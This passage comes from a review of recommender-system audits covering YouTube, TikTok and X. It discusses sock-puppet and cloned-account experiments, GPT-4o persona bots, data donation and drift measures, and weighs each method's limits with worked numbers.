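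These results are good evidence that, on desktop YouTube in early 2023, heavy partisans would have watched less partisan videos if the recommender had chosen for them. They are weaker evidence that the recommender had no part in making those people partisan. The control account replays what the person watched, and some of that came from YouTube's own recommendations. If the homepage introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2020 and she has returned to it ever since, every later visit counts as her preference in the experiment. The design measures the recommender's effect over the next 60 videos and takes the user's tastes as given, so it can't detect changes in them. A positive gap also doesn't require a special moderating feature, since a recommender that ignored history and showed everybody popular centrist videos would produce one too.

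The second experiment measured what the team call *forgetting time*, the number of videos someone must watch after a change of taste before the recommendations look like those of a moderate with no far-right past. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to copying a centrist. The 233 runs covered 44 far-right viewers.

In the sidebar, the average score reached the centrist level within about 30 videos, and far-right videos disappeared after 30 to 40. The length of the far-right history made little difference. The homepage's average score also settled after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90, and accounts with the longer history moved towards the centre more slowly. The results for the sidebar, which appears beside the video being played, fit the finding by Chandio and colleagues that YouTube's recommendations depend heavily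 on the last video opened. Auditors who recorded only the sidebar would conclude that older viewing history quickly stops affecting YouTube's recommendations, and would miss its longer effect on the homepage.

The count of 30 videos doesn't translate easily into days. To save time, the bots played each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and fit several months of viewing into two or three days. If YouTube's models give less weight to videos watched longer ago, a person who made the same switch over several months might see a different pattern. The channel scores are also rough, and a fifth of the videos had none, although one of the team's checks filled in the missing scores. Above all, the bots switched completely and immediately to a steady supply of centrist videos, whereas many people who want to get rid of a topic have nothing in particular to replace it with.

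### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested that situation on TikTok, using accounts that rejected a topic without taking up another. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had to replay every video on every bot to copy a viewing history. Kaplan and colleagues instead recorded the messages in which the TikTok app reports what a user has watched, rewrote them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok's servers. TikTok rejects messages without a valid cryptographic signature, so the team had a running copy of the app sign the forged ones. The new account then had a viewing history without having played any videos.

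To check that the copying worked, the researchers compared one account that had watched cooking videos with four clones and three blank accounts. They requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any viewing to TikTok, because scrolling through the feeds would have changed them. Even skipping a video gives TikTok information about the user. All four clones had far more cooking videos than the blank accounts, and the tests could not distinguish the clones from the original or from one another.

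In the first phase of the main experiment, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched only the videos on that topic in its feed. The researchers then made four clones of the account, which inherited its feed viewing but not its searches. In the second phase, two clones skipped every video, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In the last phase, one clone from each pair went back to watching the topic, and the other kept doing what it had done in the second phase. The researchers called it a relapse if the clone that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than the other clone in its pair.

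A preliminary test on cooking videos shows the effect of each action most clearly because it included clones that kept watching them. Cooking made up 30.5% of those clones' feeds, compared with 16% for clones that skipped the videos and 4.75% for clones that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different from that of accounts with no cooking history. The clones that used the button had also watched the videos, so pressing it was enough to outweigh the interest signaled by watching.

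| Topic | Share of feed after watching the topic | Share of baseline feed | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Skipping and pressing the button both reduced the rejected topic in all three cases, but it came back more often after skipping, in 11 of 15 runs compared with 5 for the button. Sports betting came back least often. Fitness was just as rare in the baseline feeds and came back more often, so rarity alone can't explain the difference. TikTok's restrictions on gambling content may have contributed, but with five runs per topic, the difference could easily be chance.

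The individual significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat every video as independent. With a within-account correlation of 0.05, the 400 videos from a pair of clones would provide only as much information as about 37 independent ones. In the cooking test, the button would then no longer differ significantly from skipping, but it would still differ significantly from continued watching. The fifteen repeated runs are more convincing. The button did significantly better than skipping in ten of them and about equally well in the other five. If chance had produced those differences, some should have favoured skipping.

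The bots may also not behave like real users. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts pressed "Not Interested" on every video they recognised as on the topic, for 200 videos in a row. Few people would be so persistent, especially since TikTok hides the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. The experiment also didn't cover TikTok's keyword filters or its option to refresh the feed. Many TikTok users complain that "Not Interested" doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues think this may be compatible with their results, since a real drop in unwanted videos can still be smaller than a user expects. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), which reports a sock-puppet test of similar controls on YouTube, acknowledges that an experiment with real users is more realistic than one with sock puppets.

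### Language-model personas on X

Cloning and replay both hold an account's history constant and vary what the account does next. Morosini and colleagues instead kept the same rule for how the account behaved and varied the age, gender or location visible to X.

Write *S* for the facts the platform can see or infer, π for the user's rule of behaviour (not the recommender's policy, for which the same letter often stands), and *Y* for some property of the feed, such as the percentage of political posts. An ordinary comparison between a user of type 1 and a user of type 0 estimates

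E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

in which both the visible facts and the behaviour change. The quantity that Morosini and colleagues set out to estimate keeps the behaviour the same:

Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

In words, it is the average outcome for accounts that follow rule π and display s₁, minus the average for accounts that follow the same rule and display s₀. Suppose political posts make up 45% of the feed for 55-year-olds, 30% for 25-year-olds, and 33% for an account that behaves like the 25-year-olds but gives its age as 55. Then 3 points of the 15-point gap between the age groups are a response to the stated age, and the other 12 come from behaviour.

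The behaviour rule was a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Each of 14 prompts described a persona by age, gender, race, education, home city and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The team planned 80 accounts per persona, in four groups of 20. One group used the persona's own details, and each of the others changed one fact: the birth date given to X, the gender suggested by the display name, or the state the account seemed to connect from. The prompt was the same for all four groups. For one persona, the location changed only from one Californian city to another. Because the team assigned connections by state, X probably could not detect that change.

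The often-quoted total of 1,120 accounts is the number planned. X's sign-up checks stopped many of them, and 826 ran between 5 and 28 November 2024, for an average of about 13 days each. Every day, each account had four sessions of about ten minutes in the algorithmic "For You" feed and four in the chronological "Following" feed. GPT-4o chose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, for a total of 243,259 recorded decisions.

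Comparing the two feeds gave the clearest results. The table shows how much more common each kind of post was in "For You" than in "Following", as a percentage of its share in "Following".

| Kind of post | Share of "Following" | Change in "For You" (95% interval) | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
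| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Some of the changes are smaller than the percentages suggest. Toxic posts rose by 39%, but only from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, while the 14% rise in political posts added more than five percentage points to their share of the feed. The row for right-leaning posts is the most informative, because X amplified them about equally for personas on both political sides. Matching users with posts they agree with therefore cannot explain the increase.

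However, "Following" is an imperfect baseline. "For You" also includes posts from authors the account does not follow, so the change reflects a larger pool of posts as well as a different order. Each persona followed accounts that X suggested at sign-up, so X's software had already influenced the chronological feed. The results by political leaning come from only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas. All the accounts were new, and the audit ran in the weeks after a presidential election, which are not typical.

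Changing the visible facts made little difference on average. Of the 18 estimates, one for each combination of three facts and six kinds of post, two were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. "For You" added 0.8 percentage points more toxic content for accounts that displayed an older age, and 1.6 points less polarising content for accounts in more urban states. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

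An average near zero could mean that these facts don't affect what X shows, or that they affect it in opposite ways for different people. Morosini and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they estimated the effects separately for each persona, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. For each of the six kinds of post, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. They call this analysis exploratory, which seems right with at most 20 accounts in a group. The results are a reason to look for discrimination within subgroups, but they do not yet identify any subgroup that X treats worse.

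### Whether the language model's biases cancel out

GPT-4o may be a poor imitation of a 60-year-old conservative from Alabama. Morosini and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the demographic comparisons, because the same model drives both groups of accounts and its biases cancel when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. In their discussion of limitations, they add the important restriction that this applies only to additive bias.

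If the model's habits add the same amount *b* to the result in both groups, subtraction removes it: (Y₁ + b) − (Y₀ + b) = Y₁ − Y₀. But the bias may differ between the groups, because the feed responds to what each account does. Suppose X initially shows 2 points more angry political content to accounts that give an older age, and the difference would stay at 2 points for people who ignored those posts. If the model opens the replies under every angry post, it will do so more often on the "older" accounts. X may treat this as interest and show those accounts more angry posts, and the difference might grow to 5 points. Subtraction would leave the extra 3 points in the result.

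An audit can also miss a real effect because of how its agents behave. The prompt asked the agents to react to at least one in every five posts, but they reacted to about 63% of them. They opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 6%. Such frequent reactions may give X so much information about an account that its stated age has little effect on what X recommends. The mostly null averages might therefore not hold for someone who only scrolls. The agents followed an author only 13 times in total, so the experiment could barely detect any effect that depends on whom a person follows.

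The design needs accounts of the same persona to behave alike whatever facts they display. Reaction rates were between 62.5% and 63.7% in all four groups, so the comparison is a fair test of how X responds to visible facts when GPT-4o is the user. It is uncertain how far the result applies to people.

Comparing the two feeds doesn't cancel out the effect of GPT-4o's behaviour because, as Morosini and colleagues acknowledge, the model's reactions may influence the level of amplification itself. But on the first day, when the agents had had little time to influence X, "For You" already had 38% more toxic posts than "Following", 48% more polarising ones and 30% more right-leaning ones. Over the full period, the figures were 39%, 32% and 23%. Weeks of odd behaviour by GPT-4o therefore can't have created the amplification, though they may have changed its size. The figures barely moved after the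 first week, but they are running averages over all the days so far, so a gradual change later on would be hard to see.

The choice of model may matter too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents on a social network that had identical instructions but different language models, and whose behaviour varied substantially on every measure. For instance, the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in a single community, while the other two took part in five or six. Some of that variation may be chance, because there was only one agent per model. The comparison with X is also imperfect, because these agents wrote posts and the ones on X only reacted to them. But Morosini and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so their results cannot separate X's response to a persona from its response to GPT-4o's version of that persona. Running the same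 personas on several models at the same time would show how much of the result depends on the model.

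## How data donation works and what it reveals

Data donation replaces the artificial behaviour of sock puppets with the records of real users. But the researcher no longer controls who takes part, and often has to rely on whatever data the company chooses to include.

### Three ways to collect a real feed

Many donations begin with a legal request. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. AlgorithmWatch's *What does TikTok know about you?* describes DataSkop, an app that sends TikTok this request on the user's behalf. The file usually arrives after three or four days. The app then shows users charts of their habits, and they decide whether to donate. A newer app from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) has participants log in to TikTok and authorise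 the transfer there.

A browser extension logs recommendations as the page displays them. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, built one for YouTube that recorded every recommended video, including those the user ignored, whereas YouTube's own export lists only what a person watched. But an extension can't recover anything from before it was installed, and it doesn't cover the phone app.

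Screen recording works on phones. Revealing Reality, a British research agency, had 23 children share recordings of TikTok and other apps over three weeks. The tool in *PersonaAct* (2026) synchronises the picture and sound with the user's actions, but its dataset has only two users and 1,719 videos. Recordings show the feed as the user saw it, but they take far more work to label and intrude more on people's lives.

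### One TikTok file, from request to analysis

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process. A donor requests her data in the app's settings and waits a few days for the file. The file contains a link to each video she watched and the time she started it, along with her likes, searches, shares, comments, follows, logins, private messages, purchases and profile details.

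She then opens the file on the researchers' website. Before anything leaves her device, the software removes her profile, private messages, uploaded videos, IP addresses, device details and purchases from the file. She must donate her viewing history and can choose to add other fields. The team paid $5 for the viewing history and about $1 for each additional field. At least 95% of donors included every field, even the search history, which carried a privacy warning.

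Some people tried to get paid twice by submitting their data again under a different email address. The software compared every pair of files and flagged those with more than a small overlap, which revealed 31 duplicates or near-duplicates. After these checks, the team had 347 donors and 9.2 million video views from July 2020 to February 2022.

A link doesn't include a video's subject or length, so the team visited the pages of all 4.9 million different videos and retrieved details for 83.4% of them. The rest had disappeared or belonged to accounts that had become private.

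The file also didn't include how long the donor watched each video, so the researchers worked it out from the starting times. If she started one video at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, they counted 12 seconds for the first, or 80% of a 15-second video. They treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks, so they had no viewing time for the last video before each break.

By this measure, donors watched 45% of videos to the end, and that share barely changed over time. Only 10.3% of views went to videos from accounts the donor already followed. Average daily use rose from 29 minutes on the first active day in the file to more than 50 minutes after 120 active days. The increase also appeared among the 26% of donors who had 120 active days, so it did not come from light users leaving the sample. But the team recruited only active users and rejected files covering less than three months,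 so the figures leave out people who tried TikTok and lost interest.

### What the file leaves out

A viewing history lists the videos a user was shown, but not the other candidates or the scores the recommender used to choose among them. Zannettou and colleagues call the 9.2 million views in their data recommendations, but the link and time recorded for each view don't show whether the video came from the "For You" feed, the "Following" feed or a search. TikTok's file also omits uses of the "Not Interested" button, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025).

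*Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the exports are accurate. The researchers' sock puppets watched and liked short videos in about 30 sessions per platform between October and December 2024, and the team compared its own logs with the companies' exports. TikTok's export contained every view and like but did not mark which videos were advertisements. YouTube's contained 99.5% of the activity, and Instagram's left out all the videos watched in its Reels feed.

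The puppets used TikTok on a desktop computer, and their exported data included all their likes. Only weeks later, Mosnar and colleagues found likes missing from the data of most of their web accounts. Nobody has explained the difference, so researchers who depend on likes should test the export with their own accounts at the time of the study. Zannettou and colleagues found a two-month gap in every donor's likes and suspect a fault in TikTok's logging.

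The period the data covers also varies. Karnam and colleagues looked at 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days. Some received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, even within Germany and within France. Researchers studying change over a year could use only the longer files, and they wouldn't know why TikTok had given those users more.

Deleted videos can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. *SILC* (2026) reports on 100 donors who had watched 3.9 million different TikTok videos, but the researchers could retrieve details for only 68% of them (2.65 million). *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a collection of more than 930,000 TikTok posts about two German elections, shows that a large share of political posts disappeared in the following months. Creators withdrew about twice as many as TikTok removed. The far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) was the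 most-mentioned party, and it was even more prominent among the deleted posts.

Suppose a donor watched 1,000 videos, 40 of which mentioned the AfD. If half of those and 15% of the others have disappeared by the time researchers look them up, they will find 20 AfD videos out of 836, or 2.4% instead of 4%. Looking up the videos soon after each donation reduces the error, but some videos in a newly donated file were watched months earlier.

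### How much of an early feed follows the user's interests

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the files that Zannettou and colleagues collected to estimate how often TikTok exploits what it knows about a user's interests and how often it explores new ones. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 donors. A video counted as exploitation if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the donor had liked or watched to the end.

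Slightly more than half of the videos met at least one condition. Some matches are coincidences, so the team shuffled videos between donors, keeping each at the same position in the sequence, and found that about 20% still matched. They subtracted this from the total and concluded that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30% to 50% of early recommendations. A slightly different calculation gives a single figure. If a share *p* of videos is personalised and the rest match by chance 20% of the time, then

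0.5 = *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

which makes *p* about 38%.

Both estimates treat similarity between videos as a sign of personalisation. But one football video can follow another because TikTok has inferred the user's interest or because there is a World Cup on. Comparing hashtags also misses similarities that creators didn't label. Five bots that behaved at random, some of which liked videos and followed accounts, had a rate of 31%, which suggests that the measure picks up something about real users. However, the bots ran on the website in the winter of 2022–23, after the donors' records end. The "first" 1,000 videos are the first in each donor's file, and some donors may have joined TikTok long before their file begins.

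The paper's other main finding, that likes and follows drive personalisation, has weaker support. The quarter of donors with the highest exploitation rates liked 14% of videos, compared with 3% for the lowest quarter. But several of the seven conditions count matches with videos the donor had liked, or use whom the donor followed. Someone who likes more videos gives later videos more chances to match, so her exploitation rate would rise even if TikTok ignored likes. Mosnar and colleagues compared their 2025 sock puppets with these results and found a much lower exploitation rate for accounts that followed creators. They suggest that TikTok may have begun to explore more with new users.

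### A German election, seen through donors' feeds

Before the federal election of February 2025, German journalists and researchers asked TikTok users to donate their records. Stuttgarter Zeitung, one of the newspapers involved, published the first results, which covered 681 donors. In the average feed since 1 January, 3.7% of videos had a political hashtag. About 1.2% came from parties or politicians and 1.3% from political influencers. The team calculated the percentages for each donor before averaging them, so people who watched thousands of videos counted no more than anyone else.

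*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026), a later working paper, used 624 viewing histories and a broader definition of political content that included videos referring to a party. It found that political content made up 5% of the donors' feeds over the two months before the election, and content from established news outlets about 1%. Under either definition, politics was a small part of these feeds in the middle of a national campaign. Most donors had said they were very interested in politics, so the share in other people's feeds may have been even smaller.

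Wedel and colleagues found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme political content, and most of what donors saw matched their stated preferences. But around 80% of the original 681 donors voted for the Greens or the Left, which makes the findings about party bias much less secure. Only about 135 donors supported any other party, so the study could easily have missed a bias that mainly affected conservative or far-right users.

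### Who donates, and what weighting can repair

People drop out at every stage. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reports that researchers invited 1,590 survey participants to donate TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never came back, most likely because of privacy concerns. Even people who finish may send a file researchers can't use. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that 466 participants in a field experiment during the 2024 US elections sent TikTok files, but only 119 files contained a viewing history.

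The German project lost data when TikTok changed the structure of its export during the study. Bruns (2025) noted in *TikTok Users’ Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election*, after a talk by one of the researchers, that 688 of the 981 completed donations contained a viewing history. Bruns also describes a donation project with minors, which needed consent from both children and parents. In that project, repeated requests produced different data, and the data covered periods ranging from two days to nine years.

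Recruitment determines who enters the sample. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of the donors were in Africa, where the researchers think the payment may have been more attractive. The German project recruited donors through media coverage and offered them a summary of their own viewing instead of money. Its donors were mostly women, well educated and in their twenties.

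Researchers can correct some of this by *weighting*, which means counting donors from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose 480 of 600 donors vote for left-wing parties and see 6% political content, while the other 120 see 3%. The plain average is 5.4%. If left-wing voters make up only a fifth of all users, each left-wing donor should count as a quarter of a person and each other donor as four people, which makes the weighted average 3.6%.

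The correction makes the result less precise, because so much now depends on 120 people. The effective sample, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 185 donors instead of 600. The correction also requires knowing the makeup of the full user population, and Zannettou and colleagues could not find public figures for TikTok's.

Weighting also assumes that the donors in each group resemble its non-donors. An AfD voter who answers a public broadcaster's appeal may have an unusual feed for an AfD voter, and counting him four times makes the resulting error larger. Weighting also can't represent a group with no donors or restore a missing field or a deleted video.

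Larger donations don't necessarily solve these problems. As with sock-puppet accounts, precision depends mainly on the number of donors, not the number of videos. Analyse & Tal's *What the tech giants don't want you to know* draws on more than 17 million data points from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, donated by 219 young people in Denmark. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*, the Washington Post collected histories from 1,100 TikTok users, with roughly 15 million videos from six months of 2024.

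### People who never agreed to take part

A donor can consent only for herself, but her file may include messages from friends, the names of people she follows and comments that mention her family. Zannettou and colleagues deleted private messages on the donor's own device, so the most obvious material never reached them. A search for a relative's small sports team can still identify someone, so they added a warning to the field containing searches. Screen recordings are harder to clean because a friend's message can appear over any video. Donated chatbot transcripts may contain the full text of other people's emails.

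### Why a real feed does not show what the algorithm caused

The Washington Post used its donated histories to investigate complaints that mental health videos are hard to get rid of. Its analysis of nearly 900 US users, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), compared the 50 videos before each video with the 50 after it. The Post averaged the change in mental health content separately for videos users skipped and videos they watched at least 90% of. It took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of one full viewing for mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its recommender works.

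The figures are good evidence that mental health videos followed one another closely in these people's feeds. They are weaker evidence that TikTok treats the topic differently, because users decided what to watch and when. Someone who has just been diagnosed may watch a video about her condition to the end, then search for more and follow a creator. Her next 50 videos would contain more about it even if the recommender ignored the first one. The cloned TikTok accounts avoided this problem because researchers, not users, decided which accounts would skip.

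The German data raise the same difficulty. Political content surged in donors' feeds after the conservative CDU accepted AfD votes in parliament, according to Bruns's notes. Creators probably posted more about politics that week, users may have wanted more of it, and TikTok may have promoted it. In another talk, summarised by Bruns in *Supply and Demand of Political Content on TikTok in Germany* (2025), Felix Gaisbauer argued for separately measuring what creators post, what the algorithm supplies and what users want. Donated files contain only videos that someone in the sample saw, so his team also had to collect posts directly from political accounts.

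### An experiment inside a donation

Donated data can provide evidence about causes if the researchers change something at random. Mozilla did this on YouTube between December 2021 and June 2022. Its *Quantitative study* randomly assigned 22,722 volunteers to six versions of an extension, five of which added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Four of these each sent YouTube a different message when a volunteer pressed the button: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the viewing history. In the fifth, the button secretly did nothing, and the sixth had no button.

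The dummy button made the comparison fair because participants had all chosen to reject a video, whether their button worked or not, and people who do that probably differ from people who don't. 6,147 participants rejected at least one video. Research assistants then labelled 44,434 pairs of videos, judging whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected ones.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that, compared with the dummy button, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removal from the history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* concludes that the controls have a small effect.

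Whether 43% is small depends on what a user expects from one click. Mozilla's model classed only about 2.3% of recommendations in the dummy group as too similar to a rejected video. But participants received about 25,000 recommendations each on average, so 2.3% is about 575 per person. Mozilla also acknowledges that some people may have kept watching similar videos after rejecting one, which would give YouTube a reason to recommend more.

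Random assignment makes the comparison between buttons convincing for these volunteers. But they had all installed a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, so they may not be typical of YouTube users. The percentages also describe YouTube only in a desktop browser in 2021 and 2022.

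## What audits have found about drift in feeds

Drift is a change over time, so an auditor can't measure it from one look at a feed. Auditors usually keep the videos in the order the account received them, label each by topic, and look for a trend.

### Measuring drift

The simplest measure is the share of on-topic videos in a moving window. Let s(t) be 1 if video number t is on the topic and 0 if it isn't. The share over the latest *w* videos is

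r(t) = [s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−w+1)] / w

A short window reacts quickly but jumps around, while a long one is smoother but blurs the moment of change.

*Topic entropy* measures how evenly the videos in a window are spread across topics. If topic k makes up a share pₖ of the window, then

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when every video has the same topic and 2 bits when four topics are equally common.

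*Transition probabilities* describe how likely one topic is to follow another. In the simplest version, the auditor counts how often an on-topic video follows another on-topic video (p₁₁) and how often one follows an off-topic video (p₀₁). If both stay constant, the on-topic share settles at p₀₁ / (p₀₁ + 1 − p₁₁).

Suppose an account that likes cooking receives twelve videos in this order: sport, cooking, news, gaming, sport, news, cooking, cooking, cooking, cooking, cooking, sport.

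| Videos | Cooking share | Topic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 25% | 2.00 bits |
| 5 to 8 | 50% | 1.50 bits |
| 9 to 12 | 75% | 0.81 bits |

The share of cooking videos rises and the entropy falls, which is consistent with drift towards cooking. A cooking video comes next after four of six cooking videos (67%) and after two of five other videos (40%). At those rates, cooking would settle at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.33), or about 55% of the feed, so the 75% in the last window may be a temporary high.

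Entropy measures how narrow a feed is but doesn't identify its topics. A feed that shifts from only football to only conspiracy theories has an entropy of 0 before and after the shift. Transition probabilities rest on the assumption that the feed is steady, so they work best after the drift has levelled off.

### How quickly TikTok reinforces an interest

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used these tools on 42 bots with US proxies between June and August 2024. They gave 14 bots an interest in gaming, 14 an interest in food and 14 an interest in both. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, checked whether each video's description and hashtags matched the bot's interest. If they did, the bot liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. If they didn't, the bot skipped the video after 5% to 10% of its length.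 Most bots watched around 3,000 videos in about a week.

The bots did no searching beforehand, so the study could record when TikTok's feed began to reflect their interest. A statistical test located the point where the share of on-topic videos jumped. The jump usually came within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. The February 2026 journal version reports the same finding.

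| Bot's interest | Average video at which the share jumped | On-topic share of all videos | On-topic share after an on-topic video | On-topic share after an off-topic video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 67.0% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% | 56.0% | 49.7% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% | 68.3% | 64.1% |

For comparison, gaming made up about 3% of the food bots' feeds, and food about 2% of the gaming bots' feeds. These baselines are probably too low, because the food bots skipped every gaming video, which was a signal to TikTok of low interest in gaming. Bots with no interests would have made a better baseline, but TikTok removed them.

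The last two columns of the table show that a gaming bot was almost as likely to get a gaming video after an unrelated video as after another gaming video. Once TikTok had identified the interest, it supplied a fairly steady mix of about two thirds gaming videos and one third other videos. There was no sign of a spiral in which each gaming video made the next one more likely.

Results varied widely between bots. The gaming share ranged from 53% to 92% among the gaming bots, and the food share from 37% to 86% among the food bots. These figures are higher than the averages above, probably because they leave out videos without usable text. The bots with two interests differed even more. One got 91% gaming and 2% food, while another with the same instructions got 81% food and less than 1% gaming. Chance early on may have determined which interest took over, though there is no way to confirm this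 from the study.

The difference in speed between gaming and food has several possible causes. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming may keep people more engaged, that TikTok may have more gaming videos, or that those videos may be easier to classify. A bot also can't show its interest until a matching video appears, so some of the delay may be time spent waiting for one.

The team measured diversity by dividing the number of distinct hashtags each bot saw by the total number of hashtags. Bots that saw more on-topic videos had less diverse feeds, with correlations of −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. This is partly automatic, since gaming videos share hashtags and a feed with more of them will repeat more hashtags. The correlations therefore don't show that TikTok narrowed the feeds beyond supplying the topic the bots liked.

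### Polarising topics on TikTok

A platform might treat other interests differently from harmless ones like gaming and food. Pecher and colleagues tested four polarising topics: the idea that the earth is flat, vaccination, action on climate change, and right-wing US politics. Each account supported or opposed one of these, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

In September 2025, 32 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on their side of a polarising topic. Another 32 began with the polarising videos only. All 64 then spent up to an hour a day in the "For You" feed for 15 days. They liked the videos that matched their topic and stance, and every cooking video that came up.

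For accounts that began with both topics, videos matching either interest soon made up around 70% of the feed, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Another 25 polarising videos after the third day made almost no difference.

Accounts that had begun with only a polarising topic received very different numbers of videos on it, depending on the topic. Over the 15 days, the eight politics accounts received 5,117 political videos. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. Politics grew to between 60% and 80% of the feed after the first day and stayed there. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days.

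Pecher and colleagues call this a "neutralising" effect and see signs that TikTok suppressed the three topics associated with misinformation. But the accounts' own behaviour could have produced much of it. If cooking videos are common and an account likes every one it sees, each like brings more cooking videos and leaves less room for anything else. The researchers reply that the main vaccine hashtags were about as popular as the political ones, so supply alone can't explain the gap. However, a hashtag's total can include years of old posts, so it doesn't show how many vaccine videos were circulating that September. Running some accounts that ignored cooking videos would have been a better test.

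The audit found no drift from one side of an argument to the other among accounts that had picked a side. Accounts that supported right-wing politics and accounts that opposed it both kept getting mostly videos that matched their views. The results for the other topics are weaker because some accounts saw so few videos about them. Accounts that opposed vaccination received an average of two vaccine videos in 15 days.

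In January 2026, a final four accounts liked political videos from both sides. On a scale where 1 means every political video supported the right and −1 means every one opposed it, their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is the difference between the two sides divided by their sum, opposing videos rose from 85% to 90% of the political videos. Pecher and colleagues note that events in the US at the time may explain the shift, and a test of four accounts over about ten days can't rule that out.

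### The YouTube rabbit hole

The TikTok audits measured drift towards a topic. The longest-running dispute about YouTube is whether its recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" from mild political videos to extreme ones.

In an influential early study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019; conference version 2020), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues compared three groups of channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate.

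The team traced people through more than 72 million comments. Of those who had commented on a few Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3% had previously commented only on Alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. Mainstream media channels never accounted for more than 6%. This is good evidence that part of the audience moved towards more extreme channels, but comments don't show how people found the videos.

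Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicked on them at random. Five clicks on recommended channels led from an Alt-lite channel to the Alt-right about 4% of the time, while five clicks on recommended videos did so only about 0.05% of the time. None of these recommendations reflected a viewing history, and the researchers warned against bold claims about the recommender's role. Ledwich and Zaitsev, who concluded that YouTube favoured mainstream content, had also used accounts without histories.

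Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave watch histories to 100,000 signed-out sock puppets in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. It then followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps. The team scored each video's slant based on the Twitter users who had shared it. If those users followed R prominent conservatives and L prominent liberals, the slant was (R − L) / (R + L), which runs from −1 to 1.

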